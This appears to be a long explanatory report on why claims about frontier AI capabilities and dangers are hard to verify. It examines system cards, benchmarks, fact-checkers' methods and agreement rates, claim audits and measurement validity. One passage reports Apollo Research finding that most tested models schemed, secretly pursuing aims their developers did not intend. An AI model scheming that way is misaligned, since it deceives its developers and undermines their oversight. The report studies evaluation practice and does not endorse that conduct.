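# Why claims about frontier AI capabilities are hard to verify independently

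## What a capability claim is and what checking one requires

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability claim is a statement about what such a model can or cannot do, including whether it is dangerous. The companies that build these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish capability claims with nearly every release. Customers, investors and governments act on these claims, but usually cannot repeat the tests behind them.

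### Models, tests and system cards

Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no minimum size or computing budget, so the boundary moves as models improve. Lawmakers have preferred thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and California's SB 53 at 10²⁶, as Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026).

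A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the program gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model as often as their hardware allows, and can alter it or remove its safeguards. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights, and users send requests to the company's computers, which run the model and return an answer.

An outside tester sees the output of a service, which includes more than the model's weights. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a June release, Fable 5 passes queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A member of the public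 who tests Fable 5 is therefore testing the weights and the safeguards together and cannot separate their effects.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the most quoted, has 2,500 questions ranging from mathematics to the humanities. *All evaluations*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's guide to the benchmarks it runs, describes how the exam is scored. The model gives one answer per question, a second language model compares it with the reference answer, and the score is the percentage of answers the second model accepts.

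The test set-up is everything around the model during a test: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring code. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation named after the benchmark, lists two results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to a few organisations in April 2026. The model scored 56.8% by reasoning alone, and 64.7% with web search, code execution and up to three million tokens (word fragments). Anthropic blocked web sources known to discuss the exam, and another Anthropic model graded the answers. Both scores are hard to interpret without a description of the set-up.

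Most of these numbers reach the public in a system card, the report a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers biological weapons, hacking, honesty, model welfare and several dozen benchmarks. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and generally took the figures for rival models from their developers' publications or public leaderboards.

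### Six kinds of claim

The 64.7% is a benchmark score, the simplest kind of capability claim. It is true or false today, and someone with the model, questions, tools and grader could check it by repeating the run and comparing the scores. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, wrote in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, but the headlines based on them are often misleading.

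Some capability claims compare a model with its rivals or with people. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". That sentence specifies no test, and taken literally it includes models that other companies have built but not released. Other comparisons are much more specific. The research group Epoch AI ran several companies' models on its FrontierMath problems with the same software and maximum reasoning effort. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. Another tester could show that result to be wrong. Comparisons with people tend to be less specific. In its September card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below the capability of its own researchers and engineers, and outsiders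 can't repeat that comparison because they don't have access to those employees.

Some capability claims are about a single achievement, which either happened or did not. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That is, they rewrote it in a language that lets a computer check every step. A formal proof is unusually good evidence because anyone who has the file can run the checker. The file does not establish how long the work took or how much people steered it, for which the company has the records.

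A claim of danger is a claim that a model could do serious harm. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 at a level it labels CB-1, meaning the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. This claim too is true or false today, at least in principle, although nobody can run the direct experiment and "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. Such claims can also quickly lose their practical importance. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class, then released a public version less than three months later. Both positions may have been right at the time, if the safeguards improved enough in between. An outsider could not easily tell how much the safeguards had changed and how much the company's judgement had.

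The September card also contains safety claims. Anthropic concludes, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the next level, CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's misalignment as low. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims (the model scores X) from normative ones (the model is safe enough). They count statements that a model stays below a danger threshold, or poses little risk, as normative, so both of Anthropic's conclusions are normative. Whether a model can replace a certain kind of expert is still a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. Calling a risk "low" also involves a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, which no test result can settle by itself.

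Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims are the least reproducible. They rate reproducibility as high for an ordinary image-recognition result, minimal for a red-team summary (a report by testers who tried to draw out harmful behaviour), and near zero for a company's overall conclusion about systemic risk. They based these ratings on surveys of what companies disclose, not on attempts to rerun the tests, so the ratings are better read as a ranking than as measurements.

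Last, a forecast is neither true nor false when someone makes it. In June Anthropic wrote that more capable models would arrive "in the coming months". In September it released one that, by its own tests, beat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most evaluations. The forecast came true, but Anthropic also controlled the release date. Some forecasts can never be tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That may well be a fair account of what anyone knows, but nothing that happens before 2030 could contradict it.

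### What any check needs

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. In practice, a check needs four things: a claim precise enough to be shown false, evidence that does not come only from the claimant, an agreed way to judge that evidence, and a checker who is free to publish the result.

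Brundage and colleagues complained in 2020 that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with the limited information in public, and this is still true. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, separates things that a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence. A few hundred sums could disprove the claim "Model A can be used as a calculator", but almost no test result could disprove "Model A is intelligent". The guide recommends writing down what the company asserts and what it tested, then checking whether the two match.

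A company's own test results are useful evidence, and Chan considers outright fraud rare. But the company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Chan noticed that OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Results from outside testers make this kind of selection visible. One such result appears in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which gives that model 65 points on the firm's own index, first among 74 models, based on tests the firm ran itself through the public service.

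A benchmark's scoring rule supplies an agreed way to judge a score, so the need for one is easy to overlook. For larger claims, somebody has to construct it. Brundage and colleagues borrow a scheme from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries in which an explicit argument connects each piece of evidence to the claim it supports, so that a regulator can accept or reject the reasoning as well as the data. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new Anthropic system card, found no such connection in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures suggest that the model helped a great deal but that its help did not lead to anything workable. Anthropic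 decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed that decision.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a separate threshold concerning autonomy. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing an estimate by METR, an outside evaluator, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. It is not clear that more data would have settled the disagreement.

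A checker who has everything else but isn't free to publish can still be of no use to the public. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe Anthropic's commitment to give outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports, while everyone else reads a redacted version. A reviewer who finds a flaw in a redacted passage may be able to state a conclusion but not show the reason for it. For research papers, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a confidential panel that would publish a summary of the evidence, a justification for each redaction and a statement of what the reviewers examined. Under this proposal, if even confidential review is impossible, authors could still state the claim but could not use it to justify a release.

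### Rerunning, auditing and fact-checking

People use "verification" for three activities that need different kinds of access and answer different questions.

Rerunning a test is the most direct way to check a capability claim, and it requires access to the questions, the set-up and the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam when independent testers ran it. Fable 5 still ranked at or near the top where Opus 4.8 answered in its place, but its standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures. The testers had the right questions, but they were testing a product with safeguards and had no way to examine the model without them.

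An auditor works from the company's records, such as logs, transcripts and internal risk assessments. An audit can reveal tests that the company ran but did not publish, which rerunning a test cannot do, but it depends on the company handing over complete records. Brundage and colleagues listed third-party auditing first among their recommendations, as an alternative to companies assessing themselves, and wanted a task force to work out how to conduct and fund it.

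Fact-checking compares a published statement with whatever evidence the checker can obtain. Because the checker is judging the statement, they sometimes don't need access to the model. Chan, for example, examined Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 Opus, which put it ahead of GPT-4 by 86.8% to 86.4% on a broad multiple-choice test and by wider margins elsewhere. The GPT-4 figures dated from March 2023, and OpenAI had improved the model since. A footnote mentioned that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores, perhaps because of better prompts. Chan read the researchers' code and found that they had used no special prompting, only the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. Anthropic's comparison was flawed because it used an old version of GPT-4, though Chan did not dispute the published scores and thought Opus was slightly better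 in use.

That check succeeded because a third party had tested the rival model and published its code. For most claims about AI, whoever makes the claim controls the system, often designs the test, and reports the result. A fact-checker who doubts a minister's unemployment figure can consult a statistical office that the minister does not run, but one who doubts Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5.1 has to rely mostly on Anthropic.

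Capability claims can be hard to verify even when the developer is not unusually secretive. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as their example because they regard it as the most cooperative disclosure that anyone can currently observe. The release came with a public technical report, an updated risk assessment and independent evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS. Key parts of the risk report were still redacted, and third parties could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims.

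## How fact-checkers reach a verdict and how often they agree

Fact-checking organisations judge statements that are already public. In *We Follow the Disinformation*, Mahl, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report 417 such organisations in more than a hundred countries. Fact-checking of this kind began in the 1990s to hold politicians to account, and its focus shifted towards viral posts after the 2016 US election.

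### From statement to rating

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) sets out the profession's common rules in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. To earn the network's badge, an organisation must satisfy an independent assessor on 31 criteria covering fairness, sources, funding, methods and corrections. No government, party or politician may control the organisation's editorial work. PolitiFact, an American outlet founded in 2007, described its method in its application, which Laurent Bigot assessed in *PolitiFact* (2020). Bigot approved the application after asking for one change to the corrections policy. Having an outside assessor matters here because the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, owns PolitiFact and also runs the IFCN.

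Fact-checkers start by choosing a claim. PolitiFact's journalists read transcripts, press releases and social media, and take suggestions from readers. They look for statements that are significant, sound wrong or misleading, and are likely to spread. The statement must also contain a verifiable fact, which rules out opinions, and PolitiFact allows politicians some exaggeration. Its rules don't mention predictions, but most would fail the same test, since the outlet rates a statement on the information known when the speaker made it. Mahl and colleagues note that the line between fact and opinion can be hard to draw, especially when information is scarce.

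PolitiFact more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading statements, so its ratings are a poor guide to how honest politicians are on average.

Next, the reporter asks the speaker for evidence. PolitiFact places the burden of proof on the speaker. Under the IFCN code, checkers can proceed without a reply, and they can judge the original words even if the speaker later adds caveats.

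The reporter also searches earlier fact-checks, databases and publications, and consults experts. PolitiFact seeks original documents and data, and does not take a campaign's word. Signatories to the code must check each key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. They must also tell readers about any interest that might influence a source's evidence.

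PolitiFact then gives the statement one of six ratings. A True statement is accurate with nothing important missing, and a Mostly True one is accurate but needs clarification. A Half True statement is partly accurate but omits important details or context, and a Mostly False one has some truth but ignores facts that would give a different impression. A False statement is inaccurate, and a Pants on Fire one is inaccurate and ridiculous. The reporter proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor, and then two more editors join them. They discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements. The three editors then vote on the rating, which needs at least two votes.

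Some fact-checkers refuse to use rating scales. Mahl and colleagues report that critics consider them unscientific and too reductive, although experiments suggest that readers find fact-checks with ratings more accessible. Poynter (2017) described rating as "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and warned that editors' standards may drift over time.

Finally, PolitiFact publishes the check with a list of sources so that readers can repeat the work. If an error changes the rating, PolitiFact puts a notice at the top and keeps a copy of the old version. In 2020, it corrected a check on seafood imports because the government data had mixed live weight with processed weight, which led PolitiFact to understate the share of American pollock sold abroad. Outsiders can find mistakes like this when the data are public.

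### Two claims about jobs

In early June 2026, Donald Trump told an audience in Wisconsin that African American unemployment was "doing better than it's ever done", then said he didn't know where the statistic came from. CNN called the claim false in a check that ran in CP24 as *Even Trump says he doesn't know where the hell* (2026). CNN had asked the White House for an explanation on Friday night and again on Saturday morning, and published without one. The rate was 6.6% in May, according to federal data cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *'I don't know where that stat came from, but I'll take it'*, an article about the CNN check. The claim is false because the rate had been lower in April 2024, under Joe Biden, at 5.6%.

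The other claim took more judgement. In March Trump said that the number of Americans in work had never been higher, which PolitiFact's *Jobs* page lists as Half True. The reporter, Jacobson (2026), consulted public data on total employment, health care employment, and the shares of prime-age people in the labour force and in work. Jacobson also interviewed two economists, one from a left-leaning think tank and one from a right-leaning one. A growing population tends to produce record numbers of workers, so a record is weak evidence of how well a president is doing. Job growth in Trump's second term had been unusually slow, averaging fewer than 11,000 jobs a month.

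Both checks relied on official statistics that the speaker had not compiled. These statistics are not fully independent of the president, who can dismiss the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as Trump did in August 2025. Two former commissioners, one of whom had served in Trump's first term, wrote in a letter quoted by PolitiFact that the firing "undermines the credibility of federal economic statistics". Even so, a fact-checker can compare the bureau's figures with those it published under earlier presidents.

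### How often checkers agree

A verdict would be worth little if it depended mainly on who did the checking. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing different organisations' verdicts on the same statements.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements one to four "Pinocchios", rated statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Only about one in ten statements had been checked by both outlets. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range. Lim reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 in the abstract of an earlier working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, and called that much lower than the level of agreement social scientists accept when they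 classify data.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The correction matters because two checkers who rate most statements false will often agree even if neither looks at the evidence. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two checkers each rate 80 of 100 statements false and 20 true. If they handed out those ratings at random, they would agree on about 68 statements, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they really agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. That is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

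The same kappa can therefore correspond to very different raw agreement rates. A kappa of 0.52 means about 85% agreement in this example, but only about 62% if the checkers use five ratings equally often. Basic kappa also gives all mismatches equal weight, so Half True against Mostly False counts as much as True against False.

A much larger comparison, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), found more agreement. It covered 11,639 checks by Snopes, which began by investigating internet rumours, and 10,710 by PolitiFact, all from January 2016 to August 2022. Software matched claims by shared words, giving rarer words more weight, and found a PolitiFact counterpart for 749 of the Snopes claims, about 6%. The two outlets rated 521 of these the same and 228 differently.

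Lee and colleagues then went through the 228 by hand:

| Reason for the different ratings | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam" | 98 |
| The outlets stressed different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed on a key fact | 57 |
| Snopes checked earlier and found the claim unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts conflicted | 1 |

The one conflict was over a 2014 column in which Ben Carson, later a presidential candidate, wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Social media posts said Carson had been talking about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought "anyone" referred to illegal immigrants and rated the posts Mostly True. PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated them Mostly False.

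The figure of one conflict in 749 somewhat overstates the agreement. In one of the 59 cases where the outlets differed in focus, the claim was that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up, although their salaries had not. Both outlets had the facts right, but a reader would still see two different ratings. Lee and colleagues also checked only the mismatches by hand, so if the software wrongly paired two different claims, the pair counted as agreement when both were rated False.

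In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post rated statements Trump made as president. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, 77.4% were also in the Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading claims. For 109 statements with ratings from both outlets, the correlation between the ratings was 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Most mismatches were a single step on the scale. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Post's Pinocchio ratings for Half True statements looked close to random. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won environmental awards, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land.

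The Post's database left out true statements, so Markowitz and colleagues could not fully compare verdicts of true and false. But they searched it for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found only one. This is decent evidence of agreement because the Post was trying to cover everything Trump said, though it may have missed some statements. The researchers also took a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks. Snopes had checked 8 of these statements and FactCheck.org had checked 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact on whether a statement was true.

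Fact-checkers also tend to agree when they work fast. *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016) covers seven news organisations that checked 81 claims during or just after the second debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton. Of these claims, 24 were checked by more than one organisation, and the organisations disagreed on three. In one case, Trump had said that Bill Clinton was impeached, lost a law licence and paid an $850,000 fine. Politico called this wrong because the payment was a settlement, while the New York Times called it mostly accurate because the rest was right. Both had the same evidence but gave different weight to the word "fine".

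### Why the studies seem to clash

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Lim found that two outlets often did not choose equivalent points on their rating scales. Lee and colleagues set aside differences of scale, emphasis and timing, and found that the outlets almost never contradicted each other. Both results can be right, since fact-checkers mostly agree on whether a statement is basically true but agree only moderately on how misleading it is.

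The overlap between outlets depends on how each one picks its claims. PolitiFact selects a small number that seem newsworthy. During Trump's first term, the Post tried to list every false claim, and its database was more than 30 times as long as the list of 938 PolitiFact checks that Markowitz and colleagues started from. That would explain why most of the PolitiFact list also appeared in the Post's database. When both outlets are selective, the overlap is small, and most of the claims they check get a verdict from only one outlet.

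Many AI companies' claims use accurate numbers but leave out context, as when Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with an old version of GPT-4. Such claims belong in the middle of the scale, where fact-checkers agree least.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when checkers share their sources. In April 2021 Snopes checked a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack, and rated it unproven. Three days later PolitiFact rated it false, in an article that cited the Snopes check. If several fact-checkers all relied on the same company's system card, their agreement would be little evidence that the card was right.

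### What fact-checkers have rated about AI

Professional fact-checks of AI capability claims appear to be rare. Four web searches (two for PolitiFact and one each for Snopes and the British organisation Full Fact) found only one fact-check that rated a claim about how good AI models are. The searches did not cover AFP, Reuters or the Associated Press, which also publish fact-checks, so there may be others.

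The one rated claim was Trump's statement at Davos in January 2026 that "We're leading China by a lot" in AI. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated it Half True for PolitiFact. Tuquero interviewed five specialists and consulted LMArena, a public leaderboard on which the best Chinese model ranked ninth. Epoch AI had found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, estimated the gap at three to six months, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated it at six to 18 months. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said "nanoseconds". Tuquero also compared the two countries' chips, researchers and electricity supply.

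This was a reasonable check, but it shows how much harder claims about AI are to check than claims about unemployment. Trump did not say what "a lot" meant, and Tuquero did not set a threshold, so the rating rests on a judgement that a few months is less than a lot. Some of the people quoted had a stake in the answer. Nvidia, for instance, wants to sell chips to China, and Sacks works for Trump. Tuquero gives their jobs, which helps readers allow for this. The experts thought the available figures on which models businesses prefer were generally unreliable, and Tuquero reached no conclusion on that point. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China* reports that Trump repeated the claim months later.

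Most of PolitiFact's work on AI concerns fakes. Its *Artificial intelligence* page lists 77 checks, of which 73 ended in False or Pants on Fire. They include supposed photographs of the moon from the Artemis II mission and of American airmen rescued from Iran. By contrast, PolitiFact's 1,185 checks on jobs are spread across the whole scale, and Half True is the most common rating. The 20 most recent checks on its technology page, from January 2025 to July 2026, include claims about the electricity and water that AI uses, but none about what a model can do. The page also omits the China check, so these lists are incomplete. At Full Fact, false content made with AI accounts for nearly a quarter of everything it checks, according to its *Culture & Society* page.

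Other checks have compared rumours about AI with their original source. In late 2024 social media users said that ChatGPT had been caught scheming, meaning it had secretly pursued aims its developers did not intend. Snopes traced this to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which had reported scheming in five of six models on tasks that gave them a reason to scheme. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* traced another viral claim to a senator's remark about an internal government test, which people had misread as a report of an outside attack. Both reporters could establish what the original source had said, but they would have had to repeat the tests to find out what the models could do.

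Fact-checkers have also investigated AI companies' conduct. Thompson (2026), in *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'*, rejected a rumour that Anthropic had leaked some of its own code as a joke, citing a company spokesperson's admission of error and the effort to have the code taken down. A Snopes reporter read hundreds of pages of Anthropic's internal documents to check a rumour that AI companies were destroying millions of books. A company's statements and records can be good evidence of its conduct, but they can't show whether its tests measured a model's abilities properly.

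In February 2026, Full Fact's reporters began asking the main chatbots a neutrally worded question just before publishing each fact check. Over five months, they recorded 39 major errors. For example, most of the models they asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. They could run these tests because the chatbots were open to the public and the reporters had already worked out the answers.

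None of these checks rated a company's own statement about what its model can do or how dangerous it is. Fact-checkers may have had more popular claims to check, since few people read system cards. But PolitiFact would also struggle to apply its usual method to a claim such as Anthropic's that Mythos 5.1 can't replace rare weapons experts. PolitiFact's reporters want original data and don't accept the speaker's word, and most of the original data for this claim belong to Anthropic. The IFCN code lets signatories rely on a single source when no other relevant one exists. A fact-checker using that exception could accurately report what Anthropic had found, but would have no independent grounds for calling the claim true.

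## Claims that do not say what would make them true

Fact-checkers can't look for evidence until they know what would count as evidence. Trump's "by a lot" gave PolitiFact no figure to compare with the experts' estimates, and AI companies often make similarly vague claims. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an OpenAI launch page from November 2026, includes the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Nobody can tell from the heading alone which industry OpenAI means, who sets the standard, or how many outputs would have to meet it. An accountant therefore couldn't refute the claim with one faulty spreadsheet or confirm it with a hundred good ones.

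Superlatives cause similar trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for an earlier model, describes that model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. ("Aligned" means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developers intend.) Neither quality has an agreed scale. A few lines later, the page reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a claim Epoch AI could test. Readers may easily take this score as proof of the broader claim.

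OpenAI sometimes makes precise claims. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, it reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These times are consistent with the 47% saving that OpenAI reports. The times come from simulations, but a tester who knew how OpenAI ran them could check whether the claim is wrong.

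A claim easily loses precision when other people repeat it. The headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) attributes to OpenAI the claim that Astra "Beats Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the Cost". The headline doesn't specify a task, so someone who tried both models on a tax return and preferred Fable's answer could not tell whether the headline was wrong.

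### Two attempts to count the problem

Two small audits from 2026 estimate how often company documents give readers enough information to check the claims in them. One of them, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Using a custom rubric with six fields, it found that readers could directly verify 21% of the claims, or about 13, using only the information released with them. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to the context in which the company ran it.

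A company could fix the wording by rewriting a sentence and complete the description by publishing its prompts, tools and scoring code. Giving outsiders access is harder, since it may mean releasing test questions or opening up the model.

A claim that fails Chaudhury's rubric may still be true, and outsiders may still be able to check it with other evidence, as Lawrence Chan did with the code from Microsoft's researchers. The 21% therefore measures how much the documents prove by themselves. It is also imprecise, because even if the 61 claims were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. Chaudhury presents the audit only as a proof of concept.

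In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale that follows OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. A model card is a document that describes a model, and is often much shorter than a system card.

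| Claims | Well supported | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 28.1% |

Mahule redrew the sample many times and estimated the overall share of well-supported claims at between 33.5% and 42.8%. That range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for doubts about the ratings. Another rater might have drawn the lines between ratings differently, as PolitiFact and the Washington Post did in the middle of their scales.

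Each audit uses its author's own rubric, so the 21% and the 38.1% are not directly comparable. Mahule's sample also differs from the closed frontier models, because most models on Hugging Face have public weights and the HELM reports come from testers rather than developers. Still, reporting is probably not much better than these audits found. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies that recommend ways to evaluate AI, found agreement that reporting is a weak point. The studies also defined "evaluation" differently, from a narrow way of measuring performance to an assessment of risks to society.

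### From a test score to a claim

A company can describe a test perfectly and still draw too broad a conclusion from it. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is used to measure. The term comes from fields such as psychology and education, where researchers have long had to ask whether an intelligence test, for example, measures intelligence. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), people who evaluate AI have paid limited attention to construct validity.

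Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues adapted it to AI in a 2025 paper, *Measurement to Meaning*, and summarised the result in the Stanford HAI guide for policymakers. They use five kinds of validity to judge whether a company's tests support its claims. One of their examples is the inference that a model has expert-level mathematical reasoning because it solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. For each kind of validity, the table gives the question behind it and one way the Olympiad inference could fail.

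| Validity | Question | How the olympiad inference could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Contestants solve problems that someone else has set. Experts also choose problems, build theories and work in fields that the contest leaves out. |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an accepted standard? | Models with higher olympiad scores might not do better research in the judgement of mathematicians. |
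| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability? | A model might recognise a type of problem from past contests without being able to devise a new method. |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | The organisers know that every problem has a solution and that a contestant could find it in hours. A researcher's conjecture may be false, or take years to prove. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the result? | A journal that let the model review papers because of its olympiad score could be unfair to authors in fields the contest omits. |

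The model may still have expert ability. OpenAI reports on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. This is much better evidence of expert ability, since solving open problems is what experts do. Validity depends on both the claim and the evidence, so a sound test can support one claim but not another.

Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. They consider three claims that someone might make about a model with a high score:

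- The model can answer multiple-choice questions at graduate level in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this.
- The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences. This needs more evidence, such as questions in medicine or engineering and questions with open-ended answers.
- The model can reason at graduate level in general. GPQA largely fails to support this. A company would have to show, for example, that GPQA scores rise and fall with results on real graduate exams and on reasoning tasks outside science.

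Salaudeen and colleagues call their scoring subjective and don't say how much evidence is sufficient, so two careful people could apply the framework and disagree about the second claim. But they would know what they were disagreeing about, unlike people in most arguments over whether a model "reasons".

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the individual measurements. They argue that the gap arises because AI researchers tend to jump from the concept straight to the instrument without defining it. To measure professional quality, for instance, OpenAI would first have to decide whether that means work that a client would pay for, work that an employer would accept without changes, or work that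 a panel prefers to a human's.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR, the outside evaluator, defined the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers proposed the measure because they thought benchmark scores had no clear real-world meaning, and they wanted to express a model's ability in a unit people understand, hours of human work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

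P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, since P is one half when t equals h. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person 6.75 hours or less.

The latest time-horizon figures come from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

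METR's 27 hours are a person's working time, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than an employee who already knows the project.

"Half the time" also needs explaining, because it is an average across tasks whose individual success rates can differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed an employer's two-hour task, the employer could not assume that a second attempt would succeed.

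Measured performance also depends on which tasks are chosen. METR drew its earlier set mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and made the tasks self-contained so that software could score them. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

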